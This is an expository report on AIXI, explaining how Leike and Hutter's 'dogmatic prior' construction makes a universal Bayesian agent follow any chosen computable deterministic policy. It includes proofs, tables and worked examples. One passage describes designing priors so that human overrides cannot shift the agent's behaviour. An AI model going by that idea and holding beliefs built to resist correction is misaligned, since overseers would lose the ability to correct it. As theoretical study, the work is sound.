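# Whether universal Bayesian agents like AIXI can match arbitrary computable policies

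## Agents, environments, values and universal mixtures

AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from reward by trial and error. It gives some weight to every environment that a computer could generate, updates these weights as evidence comes in, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected reward. Theorists have long treated AIXI as a gold standard for general learning agents, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the starting weights can push it towards almost any behaviour. For any computable policy, some legitimate choice of starting weights gives AIXI the same score as that policy, exactly over a finite lifetime and to within any tolerance when rewards are discounted. Whether this counts as "matching" the policy depends on the definitions of policy, value and legitimate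 starting weights, which come next.

### The cycle of action and percept

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are both finite. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

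A policy π is a rule that gives the next action for every history, including histories that the policy itself would never lead to. A stochastic policy instead gives probabilities over actions. Policies are deterministic unless described as stochastic.

An environment, written ν (or μ for the true one), gives the probabilities of the next percept from the history and the latest action. It must be chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on actions the agent has already taken but not on later ones. The setting assumes very little else. The next percept may depend on the whole history, and the agent may be unable to return to a situation it has left, so one wrong action can do permanent damage. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes instead that the last observation contains everything relevant to the next one, and often also that the agent can get from any situation to any other.

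### Discounting and value

An agent that lives forever could collect an infinite total reward, and policies with infinite totals cannot be ranked by total reward. A discount function γ prevents this by multiplying the reward at each step t by a weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum. The tail Γₜ is the sum of all weights from step t onward. Under geometric discounting, the most common kind, γₜ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 raised to the power t. If all weights after some step m are zero, the agent has a finite lifetime m, and rewards after step m do not affect its choices.

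The effective horizon is the number of future steps after which the remaining discount weight falls below a chosen fraction of the weight remaining now. With geometric discounting at 0.9 and a fraction of one per cent, the horizon is 44 steps whatever the agent's age. If the weight at step t is instead 1/t², the one-per-cent horizon is about 99 times the agent's current age, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

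Value is the expected discounted reward of a policy in an environment from a given history onward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V(h) for the value of π in ν after a history h of t − 1 steps, and let a be the action that π takes there. Then

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · ( γₜ · r(e) + Γₜ₊₁ · V(hae) )

In words: go through every percept e that might come next. For each one, count its reward r(e) at the current step's discount weight, and add the value of carrying on from the longer history, at the weight of everything that comes after. Average these sums using the environment's probabilities. Dividing by the tail brings the result back between 0 and 1, so that a value of 1 means full reward at every remaining step that counts. (If the tail is already zero, the value is 0 by convention.)

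The optimal value in an environment is the highest value that any policy can reach there. Every environment has a policy that reaches this value, because rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discount weights are summable. That policy depends on the environment, which the agent does not know.

### Weighting programs by their length

Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s how to handle that kind of ignorance in pure prediction, where the task is to continue a sequence of symbols without taking any actions. His method uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written for any other computer. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from, and a program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

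Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, traces the scheme to two maxims: Ockham's, to choose the simplest explanation that fits, and Epicurus's, to keep every explanation that fits. The weights 2^(−ℓ) use base 2 because no program in the relevant set is the beginning of another, and for any such set of binary strings they add up to at most 1. Each weight is also the probability that coin flips, fed to the machine as input, spell out that program.

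The predictor discards programs whose output conflicts with the data, then predicts whichever next bit has more of the remaining weight. Suppose some program of ℓ bits prints the true sequence. The predictor never discards it, so the remaining weight never falls below 2^(−ℓ). Each wrong guess at least halves the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the true bit held at most half of it. So the predictor makes at most ℓ wrong guesses.

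In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) extended the idea to agents by giving each program the agent's actions as a second input. The program reads the actions one by one and prints a percept after each. Its weight is still 2^(−ℓ), and it still drops out when its output conflicts with what the agent has seen. Random environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

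### Why the class is the lower semicomputable one

The class of hypotheses is slightly wider than the obvious choice, all computable probability distributions, because the halting problem prevents any procedure from listing exactly those distributions or deciding whether a given function is a probability distribution at all. Leonid Levin widened the class in two ways. First, a probability only has to be lower semicomputable, which means that some program produces ever better estimates of it from below but need not indicate how close they are. Second, the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, which allows for programs that stop printing. Leike and Hutter suggest reading the shortfall as a chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies, and add that nothing depends on this interpretation.

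A procedure can list this wider class. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) explains that the class is special because the weighted sum of all its members is itself a member, which is not true of the narrower class. One distribution dominates another if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. No distribution that an algorithm can compute to any stated accuracy dominates all the computable ones. A still wider class, in which estimates may approach the true number from both sides with no guarantee about the error, also has no member that dominates the rest. Hutter's theorems concern sequences, but the membership property carries over to environments that take actions as input. This will matter later because it makes it possible to build a new environment out of the mixture itself.

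### The universal mixture and AIXI

A universal mixture, written ξ, is a weighted sum of all environments in the lower semicomputable class, each with positive weight:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

The sum runs over every ν in the class, with prior weights w(ν) that add up to at most 1. A universal Turing machine can define these weights through program length, giving ν the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that identifies ν. It can also define the mixture directly, by adding up the weights of all programs that print the given percepts in response to the given actions. Leike and Hutter call these two definitions equivalent but not necessarily equal. For sequence prediction they agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates.

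The definition does not require weights based on program length, though. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, require only that the weights be positive, lower semicomputable and sum to at most 1, so a simple environment need not get more weight than a complicated one.

AIXI is any policy that maximises value in a universal mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula for an agent with a finite lifetime. The formula alternates between a maximum over the agent's next action and an average over the next percept until the end of the agent's life. Every program that fits the history contributes to the averages, with shorter programs given more weight. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no algorithm can carry this out exactly.

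Each combination of universal mixture and discount function has its own AIXI. Even with both fixed, two actions can tie for the highest value, and the definition then permits either. Leike's thesis reserves the name for agents whose priors are based on program length, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) allows any lower semicomputable universal prior and treats program length as the natural choice among them. The 2015 results require the broader sense.

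### Two facts about mixtures

After a history h, the weight of each environment moves from w(ν) to its posterior weight:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability ν assigns to the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h. Environments gain weight when they assign high probability to the observed percepts. Only the percepts, not the actions themselves, count as evidence.

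A fixed policy's value in a mixture is the average of its values in the components under these posterior weights. This holds because the mixture's forecast of what comes next is the posterior-weighted average of the components' forecasts, and expected reward is linear in the probabilities. The *optimal* value in the mixture can be lower than the average of the components' optimal values, because the agent must commit to a single policy and different components can have different optimal policies.

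The other fact is the mixing lemma of Leike and Hutter. Take a universal mixture ξ with a lower semicomputable prior, any environment ρ in the class, a positive fraction q and a second fraction q′ that may be zero, with q + q′ at most 1. Then

ξ′ = q · ξ + q′ · ρ

is again a universal mixture. The proof is one line. Every old weight shrinks by the factor q and stays positive, ρ gets q′ on top of its share, and the total does not exceed 1.

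The lemma sets no minimum for q. Leike and Hutter give an example with q = 0.001 and q′ = 0.999, where ρ is an environment in which one first action brings reward 1 forever and the other brings reward 0 forever. In the resulting mixture, a policy that starts with the good action has a value above 0.999, and one that starts with the bad action has a value below 0.001, whatever either does afterwards. All the other environments still have positive weight, but together they can hardly affect a policy's value.

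### A worked example

This example uses a mixture of two environments. A universal mixture needs more, but the arithmetic is the same. The agent has two actions, left and right, and observes only a reward of 0 or 1. It acts for two steps, both with discount weight 1.

| Environment | Chance that left pays 1 | Chance that right pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The agent starts with equal prior weights on environments A and B. If it takes right, it receives 0 with probability 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B, so the mixture gives that percept probability 1/2. After the agent receives 0, the posterior weight of A is (1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for B. One step remains, so value is expected reward. Left is worth 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 0.625 and right is worth 0.375, so the agent switches to left.

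Its two possible first actions tie. Each has an expected reward of 0.5 at the first step and leads to 0.625 at the second, for a value of 0.5625. An agent that knew its environment would get 0.75 in either A or B, which is 0.1875 more. The difference comes from not knowing which environment it is in.

If only the prior changes, to 1/10 for A and 9/10 for B, the agent first chooses right, which is worth 0.7 against 0.5 for left. If it again receives 0, the posterior weights become 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. Right is then worth 0.625 and left 0.375, so the agent chooses right again. The two priors therefore lead to opposite actions after the same history, with the same two candidate environments.

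In this example, a longer lifetime would remove the difference. Each further 0 from right triples the odds in favour of A, and after the third 0 in a row the weights favour A even under the lopsided prior. This happens because the agent's preferred action keeps producing evidence about which environment it is in.

### What a change of machine costs

A different universal Turing machine gives different program lengths, and so a different prior. For prediction this hardly matters in the long run. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other using a fixed translator of c bits, so a program of ℓ bits on the first machine has a counterpart of ℓ + c bits on the second, and the limit on wrong guesses rises from ℓ to ℓ + c. The increase is the same constant for every sequence, a result known as the invariance theorem for prediction. The mixing lemma is just as harmless for prediction,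 since keeping only a thousandth (about 2^(−10)) of the old mixture adds at most ten errors.

The constant can still be large, and Leike points out that it rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. If the shortest program for the sequence on some machine is longer than m bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee even one correct guess in the first m. But for any fixed machine, however badly chosen, the errors on a computable sequence eventually stop.

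Hutter expected something similar for agents, writing in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the AIXI model "(slightly)" depends on the choice of machine. Twelve years later, Leike and Hutter wrote in their abstract that no invariance theorem for AIXI is known, and in their introduction that none can exist. They base the stronger claim on the mixtures they build with the mixing lemma.

A mistake can do more harm when acting than when predicting. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a wrong guess adds only one error, and the observed symbol corrects the weights. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so AIXI's forecasts become accurate for those actions but not necessarily for others. In the environment where the first action fixes the reward forever, a wrong first action loses the entire value, and the agent has no later chance to use what it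 learned.

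## Deciding what it means to match a policy

The claim that AIXI can match a policy can mean at least three things. These differ in whether someone chooses the mixture before or after seeing the policy, and in whether AIXI must do well on average or in each environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter had trouble stating what a universally optimal agent should achieve, and wrote that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

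V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν from the start. V(AIXI, ν) is the same quantity for AIXI with a given mixture.

### Three claims

The *emulation claim* lets the mixture depend on the policy. For every computable policy π and every tolerance ε above zero, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI satisfies, in every environment ν,

|V(AIXI, ν) − V(π, ν)| < ε

The *average claim* fixes the mixture first. For any universal mixture with weights w(ν), and for every policy π,

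Σ w(ν) · V(AIXI, ν) ≥ Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The *every-environment claim* also fixes the mixture first, but drops the averaging. For every policy π and every environment ν,

V(AIXI, ν) ≥ V(π, ν)

A weaker version of the every-environment claim is that the agent eventually does as well as any policy, once it has had time to learn.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters in the emulation claim because different policies can require different mixtures. For example, no single mixture could make AIXI copy both a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right, since the two disagree about the first action.

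The emulation claim is also two-sided, in that the right weights can make AIXI as good or as bad as any computable policy. If π earns almost nothing in some environment, the AIXI built to copy it earns almost nothing there too. The other two claims are only that AIXI does at least as well as its rivals.

Leike and Hutter proved the emulation claim for deterministic policies, even in environments that no computer can simulate. The next section explains the construction. In Leike's thesis, the theorem behind this result specifies a computable deterministic policy, but its corollary has only "computable policy". The corollary needs the word "deterministic" too, as an example below will show.

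### What the average claim guarantees

The claim about the average holds by definition, because each side of the inequality is a policy's value in the mixture and AIXI maximises that value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIXI as Bayes-optimal by definition, meaning optimal with respect to its own prior.

The claim also covers competing policies that are uncomputable or stochastic. A stochastic policy cannot do better on average than the best deterministic policy, because its value is an average of the values of deterministic policies.

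The average claim is also compatible with AIXI copying a terrible policy. Suppose AIXI with some mixture comes within ε of π's value in every environment. Then their weighted average values are also within ε of each other, so the weights that make AIXI behave like π also make π nearly optimal under that mixture.

Hutter shows in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if a policy does worse than AIXI in only one environment λ, its advantage in any other environment η is at most its loss in λ times w(λ)/w(η), where w is the weight AIXI gives each environment. If the weights are based on program length, an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer has 1/1024 of the weight. A policy that loses 0.0005 in the simpler environment could then gain up to 0.512 in the more complicated one, and AIXI would still do at least as well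 on the weighted average.

### The bound for a single environment

The average claim implies something about each individual environment. We derive the form below from an inequality in Hutter's theorem.

Let μ be the true environment, with prior weight w, and let π be any policy. Separate μ from the other environments in the average claim and rearrange:

w · ( V(π, μ) − V(AIXI, μ) ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · ( V(AIXI, ν) − V(π, ν) ), summed over all ν other than μ

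The left side is AIXI's shortfall in μ, multiplied by the weight of μ. The right side is AIXI's weighted advantage everywhere else. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage in any one environment is at most 1. The weights of the other environments add up to at most 1 − w, so the whole right side is at most 1 − w. Dividing by w gives

V(π, μ) − V(AIXI, μ) ≤ (1 − w)/w

With w = 0.6, the shortfall is at most 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so if the best policy for μ earns full reward, AIXI's value is at least one third. With w = 2^(−100), the bound is 2^100 − 1, or about 10^30, which is uninformative because a shortfall can never exceed 1.

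At the start of the agent's life, the bound is informative only if w is greater than 1/2, because it reaches 1 at w = 1/2. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most one environment in the class can meet this condition. Under a prior based on program length, an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has weight 2^(−100). A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of plain text, and most interesting environments need far longer programs.

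A better derivation could not improve the bound much. Suppose that the first action fixes the reward forever, as follows:

| Environment | Weight | Reward forever after left | Reward forever after right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Left and right are both worth 0.6 on average (for right, 0.6 · 1/3 + 0.4 · 1), so AIXI may go right. If A is the true environment, it then falls exactly two thirds short. A universal mixture must also give some weight to all the other environments, but the shortfall can come as close to two thirds as one likes.

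The mixing lemma implies that if a designer gives one environment μ a weight of 0.999, AIXI falls short by at most about 0.001 in μ. But the designer has to know which environment to favour, and the guarantee doesn't extend to any other.

Evidence can also raise the weight of the true environment. AIXI maximises value after every history, so the same derivation works from any history onward, with the posterior weight in place of w. In the previous section's worked example, a single reward of 0 raised the weight of environment A from 1/2 to 3/4, which lowers the bound from 1 to 1/3. The actual shortfall in A from then on was zero. However, the true environment's weight may never exceed 1/2, because two environments that differ only after actions AIXI never takes will keep the same ratio of weights forever.

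### Why no agent can match every policy from the first step

The claim that a Bayesian agent can match any computable policy in every environment is false for every mixture, and two environments are enough to prove it. In both, only the first action has any effect.

| Environment | Reward forever after left | Reward forever after right |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 1 | 0 |
| H₂ | 0 | 1 |

Hutter used this pair of environments, which he called the HeavenHell example, to show that no single policy does well in both. His agent picks a definite first action. This report extends the argument to agents that randomise.

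Suppose an agent goes left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. Its value is p in H₁ and 1 − p in H₂. The policy "go left" has value 1 in H₁, and "go right" has value 1 in H₂. The agent therefore falls short by 1 − p in H₁ and by p in H₂. These shortfalls add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more.

The argument doesn't depend on the agent's prior, its computing power or its discount function. Both environments are computable, so every universal mixture includes them. An agent that flips a fair coin falls short by one half in each environment, and no agent can do better in its worse environment. A deterministic agent, such as an AIXI that breaks ties by a fixed rule, does perfectly in one environment and gets nothing in the other.

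The result gets worse with more actions. Given n actions, take n environments, each of which gives reward 1 forever after a different first action and 0 after any other. The agent chooses at least one first action with probability at most 1/n, so it falls short by at least 1 − 1/n in the environment that rewards that action. With ten actions, the shortfall is at least 0.9.

The pair H₁ and H₂ also shows why the emulation claim needs deterministic policies. If π flips a fair coin to choose its first action, its value is one half in both environments. Every mixture has at least one deterministic optimal policy, whose value is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it differs from π's value by one half in both. If the mixture makes left and right tie, an AIXI could flip a coin as well, but the emulation claim covers every AIXI for the chosen mixture, including the deterministic ones, so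 it fails for this π.

### How far to blame AIXI

Since every agent fails the every-environment claim, AIXI's failure doesn't show that its prior is bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the same point with a similar example, in which an agent may miss paradise if it never tries an action but may cause disaster if it does. Guaranteeing high reward therefore requires some further assumption.

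Hutter proved a conditional version of the every-environment claim. If a single policy comes within δ of the best possible value in every environment of some class, then the agent that maximises value in a mixture over that class comes within δ/w of the best possible value in an environment of weight w. If δ is tiny, this guarantee can be useful even when w is small. In the full computable class, however, H₁ and H₂ force δ to be at least one half, so the guarantee is again empty unless w exceeds one half.

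An agent can also do badly when no mistake is irreversible. In another of Hutter's examples, one of N possible actions always gives reward 1 and the rest always give 0. Whatever order the agent tries them in, the rewarding action could be the last, so the agent may fail N − 1 times. Identifying that action takes only about log₂ N bits, which is about 20 bits for a million actions. A predictor would make only about 20 mistakes on a sequence that simple, while the agent may make about a million. The agent eventually finds the right action, however, and can then earn full reward forever.

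That suggests judging an agent only from the situations it reaches. Hutter proposed counting a wrong first action in the HeavenHell example as one wrong decision instead of a lifetime of lost reward, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is fairer to the agent but very lenient. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out, an agent in hell counts as successful under such a standard, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

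Even with this leniency, the eventual version of the every-environment claim fails in general. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that rules it out for every deterministic policy, including AIXI. A later section examines why.

| Claim | Who chooses the mixture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation: nearly the same value as a given computable policy in every environment | Someone who already knows the policy | Proved for deterministic policies; false for some stochastic ones |
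| Average: at least as good as every policy on the weighted average | The designer, before seeing the policy or the environment | True by definition |
| Every environment, from the first step | The designer, before seeing the policy or the environment | False for every mixture |
| Every environment, eventually | The designer, before seeing the policy or the environment | False in general |

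## Building a mixture that makes AIXI follow a chosen policy

To make AIXI follow a policy π, Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives most of its weight to an environment in which any departure from π leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. AIXI with this mixture follows π because it predicts that any other action would almost certainly lose it all future reward. Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to π as if to an ideology.

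### The theorem

For any computable deterministic policy π, universal mixture ξ, and threshold ε > 0, the theorem gives another universal mixture ξ′. Under ξ′, π's next action is the only optimal action whenever every action so far is the one π would have taken and the value of π under ξ from that point onward is greater than ε.

Here ε is the minimum expected performance required of π. In the emulation claim, ε was the tolerated difference between two values. The next section explains how to get from one use of ε to the other.

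As long as the condition holds, π's action is the only optimal one, so every AIXI for ξ′ follows π, regardless of how it breaks ties. The theorem assumes nothing about the true environment, because the condition depends only on ξ, π and the history.

### The punishing environment

The punishing environment ρ produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, ρ returns one fixed percept with a reward of 0 at every step from then on, whatever the agent does.

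| What has happened so far | Probability of the percepts under ρ |
|---|---|
| Every action agrees with π | The same as under ξ |
| The agent departed at step k, and every percept from step k onward is the zero-reward percept | The probability under ξ of the percepts before step k |
| The agent departed at step k, and some percept from step k onward is a different one | 0 |

The mixture ξ is itself a lower semicomputable environment, so ρ can copy it. The mixing lemma applies only to members of the class, so ρ must belong to the class too. This requires π to be computable, because a program for ρ has to compare each of the agent's actions with the action π would take. If they all agree, the program prints estimates that rise toward the probability ξ gives to the percepts. If one differs, the program does the same using only the percepts before the departure, but prints 0 if any later percept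 is not the one ρ prescribes.

No other program could avoid this. Suppose some program did estimate ρ from below. We could take a history that agrees with π, add a percept with a non-zero reward, and run the program's estimates for every possible next action in parallel. Only π's action gives this longer history a positive probability, so the first estimate to rise above zero would reveal π's action. The program would therefore let us compute π, at least on the histories that π can reach.

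The policy must also be deterministic. If π used a coin flip to select between two actions, both would be consistent with π, so ρ would have no deviation to penalize.

### The new mixture and the proof

The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ρ + (ε/2) · ξ

By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture. The lemma requires rational fractions, so if ε is irrational, the designer uses a slightly smaller rational number. The two weights add up to less than 1 when ε is below 1, which the definition permits. Only their ratio affects AIXI's choices. Dividing each weight by the total gives ρ a share of 1/(1+ε) and ξ a share of ε/(1+ε), so a smaller ε gives the threat more weight.

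Suppose the agent has followed π so far and π's value under ξ from here on is v > ε. The proof compares π's next action with any other action.

Both components gave the same probability to everything the agent has seen, because ρ copies ξ until the agent departs from the policy. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their shares are still 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε).

If the agent continues with π, it can expect the same percepts under ρ as under ξ. The policy is worth v in both components, so its value in the mixture is

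1/(1+ε) · v + ε/(1+ε) · v = v

There may be an even better plan that begins with π's action, so that action is worth at least v.

Any other action is worth 0 under ρ, no matter what the agent does afterwards. Under ξ it is worth at most 1, because no value exceeds 1. Its value in the mixture is therefore at most

1/(1+ε) · 0 + ε/(1+ε) · 1 = ε/(1+ε)

This is less than ε, and v is greater than ε, so π's action is strictly better than every alternative. AIXI takes it and receives a percept. The new history also agrees with π, so the same argument applies at the next step if π's value under ξ is still above ε.

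### A policy worth 0.3

With ε = 0.01, ρ has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005, or 100/101 and 1/101 of the total. AIXI is therefore about 99 per cent sure that departing from π leads to hell. If π is worth 0.3, following it is worth at least 0.3, and departing from it is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099.

AIXI still follows π, no matter how much better the alternatives are under ξ. Suppose another action has a value of 0.95 under ξ, more than three times the value of π. In the new mixture, that action has a value of only 0.95/101, or about 0.0094.

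More generally, if the best value after a departure is u under ξ, departing is worth u/101 in the new mixture. AIXI can depart only if u/101 is at least v, which means u must be at least 101v. The table shows what happens as the policy gets worse.

| Value of π under ξ (v) | Value under ξ that a departure needs (101 · v) | Can AIXI depart? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30.3 | No |
| 0.02 | 2.02 | No |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | No |
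| 0.0095 | 0.96 | Only for something close to full reward |
| 0.005 | 0.505 | Only for at least about half of full reward |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | Only for at least about a tenth of full reward |

At v = 0.01 the theorem no longer applies, since it requires a value above ε, but the inequality in the proof holds until v drops to 1/101. Even below that point, AIXI departs from π only if the reward available under ξ is high enough to justify a gamble that AIXI expects to lose 100 times out of 101.

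Once AIXI departs from the policy, the threat no longer affects its choices, because every action is then worth 0 under ρ. The ranking of actions depends on ξ alone, so AIXI behaves as an AIXI for ξ would after the same history. If it receives anything other than the zero-reward percept, the weight of ρ also falls to zero. A single departure would therefore refute a false threat, but given its prior, AIXI expects to lose far too much reward by departing.

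### Why experience does not help

AIXI acts correctly here, since it updates its weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected value. If the odds really were 100 to 1 that departing from the policy would forfeit all future reward, then following a policy worth 0.3 would be the right decision. The problem is the odds, which the designer fixed before the agent had seen anything.

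Nothing AIXI observes while following π can change those odds, because ρ and ξ differ only in what they predict after AIXI departs from π. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, contrasts this with passive learning, where enough data can overcome any bias in a universal prior.

As long as AIXI follows π, the change of prior does not affect its forecasts. For any history that agrees with π, ξ′ assigns the percepts exactly (1+ε)/2 times the probability that ξ does. This factor is the same at every step, so it cancels out of the conditional probability of the next percept.

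*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* is consistent with the strong guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that very poor decisions are compatible with those guarantees because the limit on prediction errors, though finite, can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence. With a dogmatic prior, the agent can act badly without making any extra prediction errors, because the forecasts that keep it from exploring concern actions it never takes.

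AIXI can keep following π forever as long as π's value under ξ stays above ε. That value is a forecast of future reward, and it becomes accurate over time for the actions AIXI takes, as a later section explains. A policy that keeps earning well above ε will therefore eventually have a forecast above ε too. Before then, AIXI may stop following π if ξ still underestimates π's future reward, and the next section shows how to choose ε to account for this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

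### An agent that only outputs "I am stupid"

In a simple example from an online forum discussion of the theorem, the policy π outputs the sentence "I am stupid" at every step. The designer assigns a small weight to an ordinary universal mixture and the rest to an environment that behaves like that mixture as long as the agent outputs this sentence, but gives reward 0 forever if the agent ever outputs anything else. The resulting agent is a legitimate AIXI, and it keeps repeating the sentence.

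People who wanted AIXI to stop repeating the sentence could try giving it zero reward. As the zeros accumulate, the expected reward under ξ for repeating the sentence falls. Once it is low enough, AIXI has so little to lose that it may try something else.

But this requires the punishment to be nearly perfect. Suppose ε is one in a million, and a hardware fault gives the agent a reward of 1 on average once every 100,000 steps. Once ξ estimates this rate accurately, the value of repeating the sentence is about 0.00001. This is ten times ε, so the agent keeps repeating it. The designer can make ε arbitrarily small, so however rare the accidental rewards are, some dogmatic prior will keep the agent repeating the sentence.

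One could also override the agent's controls so that it outputs a different action. If a non-zero reward follows, the weight of ρ drops to zero and ρ no longer affects the agent's choices. However, a designer who expects this can make ρ copy ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punish departures only after that. No override during those steps can produce evidence against the threat. A later section considers whether some reasonable restriction on priors would exclude such constructions.

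### Dogmatic priors in familiar tasks

Leike and Hutter also describe the effect on some standard learning tasks. In one, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, for an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. In a bandit problem, where the agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay forever with any machine whose expected reward is above zero.

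The prediction example fails if the agent cares only about its next reward. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction in this case, and Leike and Hutter comment that "no threat of hell can deter" such a short-sighted agent. The threshold ε helps explain why. When π is about to guess wrong, its next reward is 0. Once ξ predicts this with high probability, the value of π falls below ε, and AIXI risks almost no reward by guessing differently. An agent that looks further ahead also counts future correct guesses, which keep the value of π near 1/3.

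Aslanides ran a small simulation of the same effect. The agent starts in the corner of a grid and can earn reward by finding a dispenser. Its prior assigns high probability, but not certainty, to the neighbouring squares being traps. An agent in a trap loses 5 points per step forever, while an agent waiting in the corner loses 1 point per step. The agent waited in the corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward, although the grid contained no traps.

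The proof can be used to estimate how strong such a belief must be. Aslanides's dispensers give 100 points. On a scale where −5 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1, waiting is worth 4/105, or about 0.038. Moving is worth 0 if the square is a trap and at most 1 if it isn't. The agent will therefore stay where it is if it is more than about 96 per cent sure of a trap, however large the rewards elsewhere in the grid. This agent used a small set of candidate environments and an approximate planner, so the run illustrates the mechanism but does not reproduce the full universal construction.

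### A punishing twin for every environment

The 2015 proof works only if the mixture ξ is in the class of environments, because otherwise ρ, which copies ξ, might not be in the class. The class of lower semicomputable environments meets this condition, but the narrower class of all computable environments does not.

In his 2016 thesis, Leike removes the condition by building many punishing environments instead of one. Every environment ν gets a twin, which behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows π and pays 0 forever after a departure. If ν and π are both computable, the twin is computable too. The new mixture is

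ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · Σ w(ν) · twin(ν)

Each environment keeps a fraction ε of its old weight, and its twin receives the rest. Environments that differ only after departures from π share a twin, which receives weight from all of them. An environment that already punishes every departure in this way is its own twin.

The rest of the proof is much as before. An environment and its twin give the same probability to everything the agent sees while following π, so these observations can't change their relative weights. They can still shift weight between environments that respond differently to π, so AIXI may become almost certain of what will happen if it keeps following π, while the odds of punishment for departing stay the same. The components now have shares of exactly 1 − ε and ε, so departing is worth at most ε, a slightly higher bound than the earlier version's ε/(1+ε). If ε = 0.01 and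 following π is worth 0.3, departing is worth at most 0.01.

A class of two environments shows the advantage of this. In the first, going left gives a reward of 0.3 and going right gives 1, regardless of past actions. Let π be "always go left". The second environment, the twin, also gives 0.3 for going left, but gives 0 at every step from the first time the agent goes right. Neither environment is a mixture of the two, so the 2015 construction cannot be used. With weights of 0.01 on the first environment and 0.99 on the twin, always going left has value 0.3 and going right has value 0.01, so AIXI always goes left. If the first environment is the true one, AIXI receives 0.3 at every step when it could have received 1.

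The class must contain the twins, which punish a single departure from the chosen policy forever. Leike and Hutter say that dogmatic priors can affect any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to the agent's actions, if the designer can choose the weights freely, with an important exception for ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and the agent can always get back to any situation, so no departure can be punished forever. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as it ages, its value approaches the best achievable value in every environment of this kind.

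## Matching the value over a finite lifetime or a discounted future

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI takes the same action as π as long as π's value under the original mixture ξ is above the threshold ε. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the designer must set ε low enough that this condition holds at every step, and AIXI then copies π exactly and matches its value. If the agent lives forever and discounts its rewards, the designer picks k so that the rewards after step k add little to the total value, and must set ε low enough that AIXI copies π for the first k steps.

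### Copying a policy for a whole lifetime

An agent with lifetime m acts m times, and before each action it has seen a history of at most m − 1 steps. There are finitely many percepts, so there are finitely many such histories.

After each of these histories, π's value under ξ is positive, because ξ includes an environment that produces exactly the percepts in that history, whatever the agent does, and then gives reward 1 at every later step. This environment has positive weight and is consistent with the history. There are finitely many of these values, so the designer can choose a positive ε below all of them.

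The theorem on dogmatic priors then applies at every step of the agent's life, so π's action is always the only optimal one and every AIXI for the new mixture follows π to the end. Because AIXI takes the same actions as π, its value equals π's exactly in every environment. Leike and Hutter state this as a corollary under the heading that every policy is an AIXI when the lifetime is finite. Their wording also includes histories of exactly m steps, but no reward remains at that point and all actions tie, so π's action is uniquely optimal only for shorter histories.

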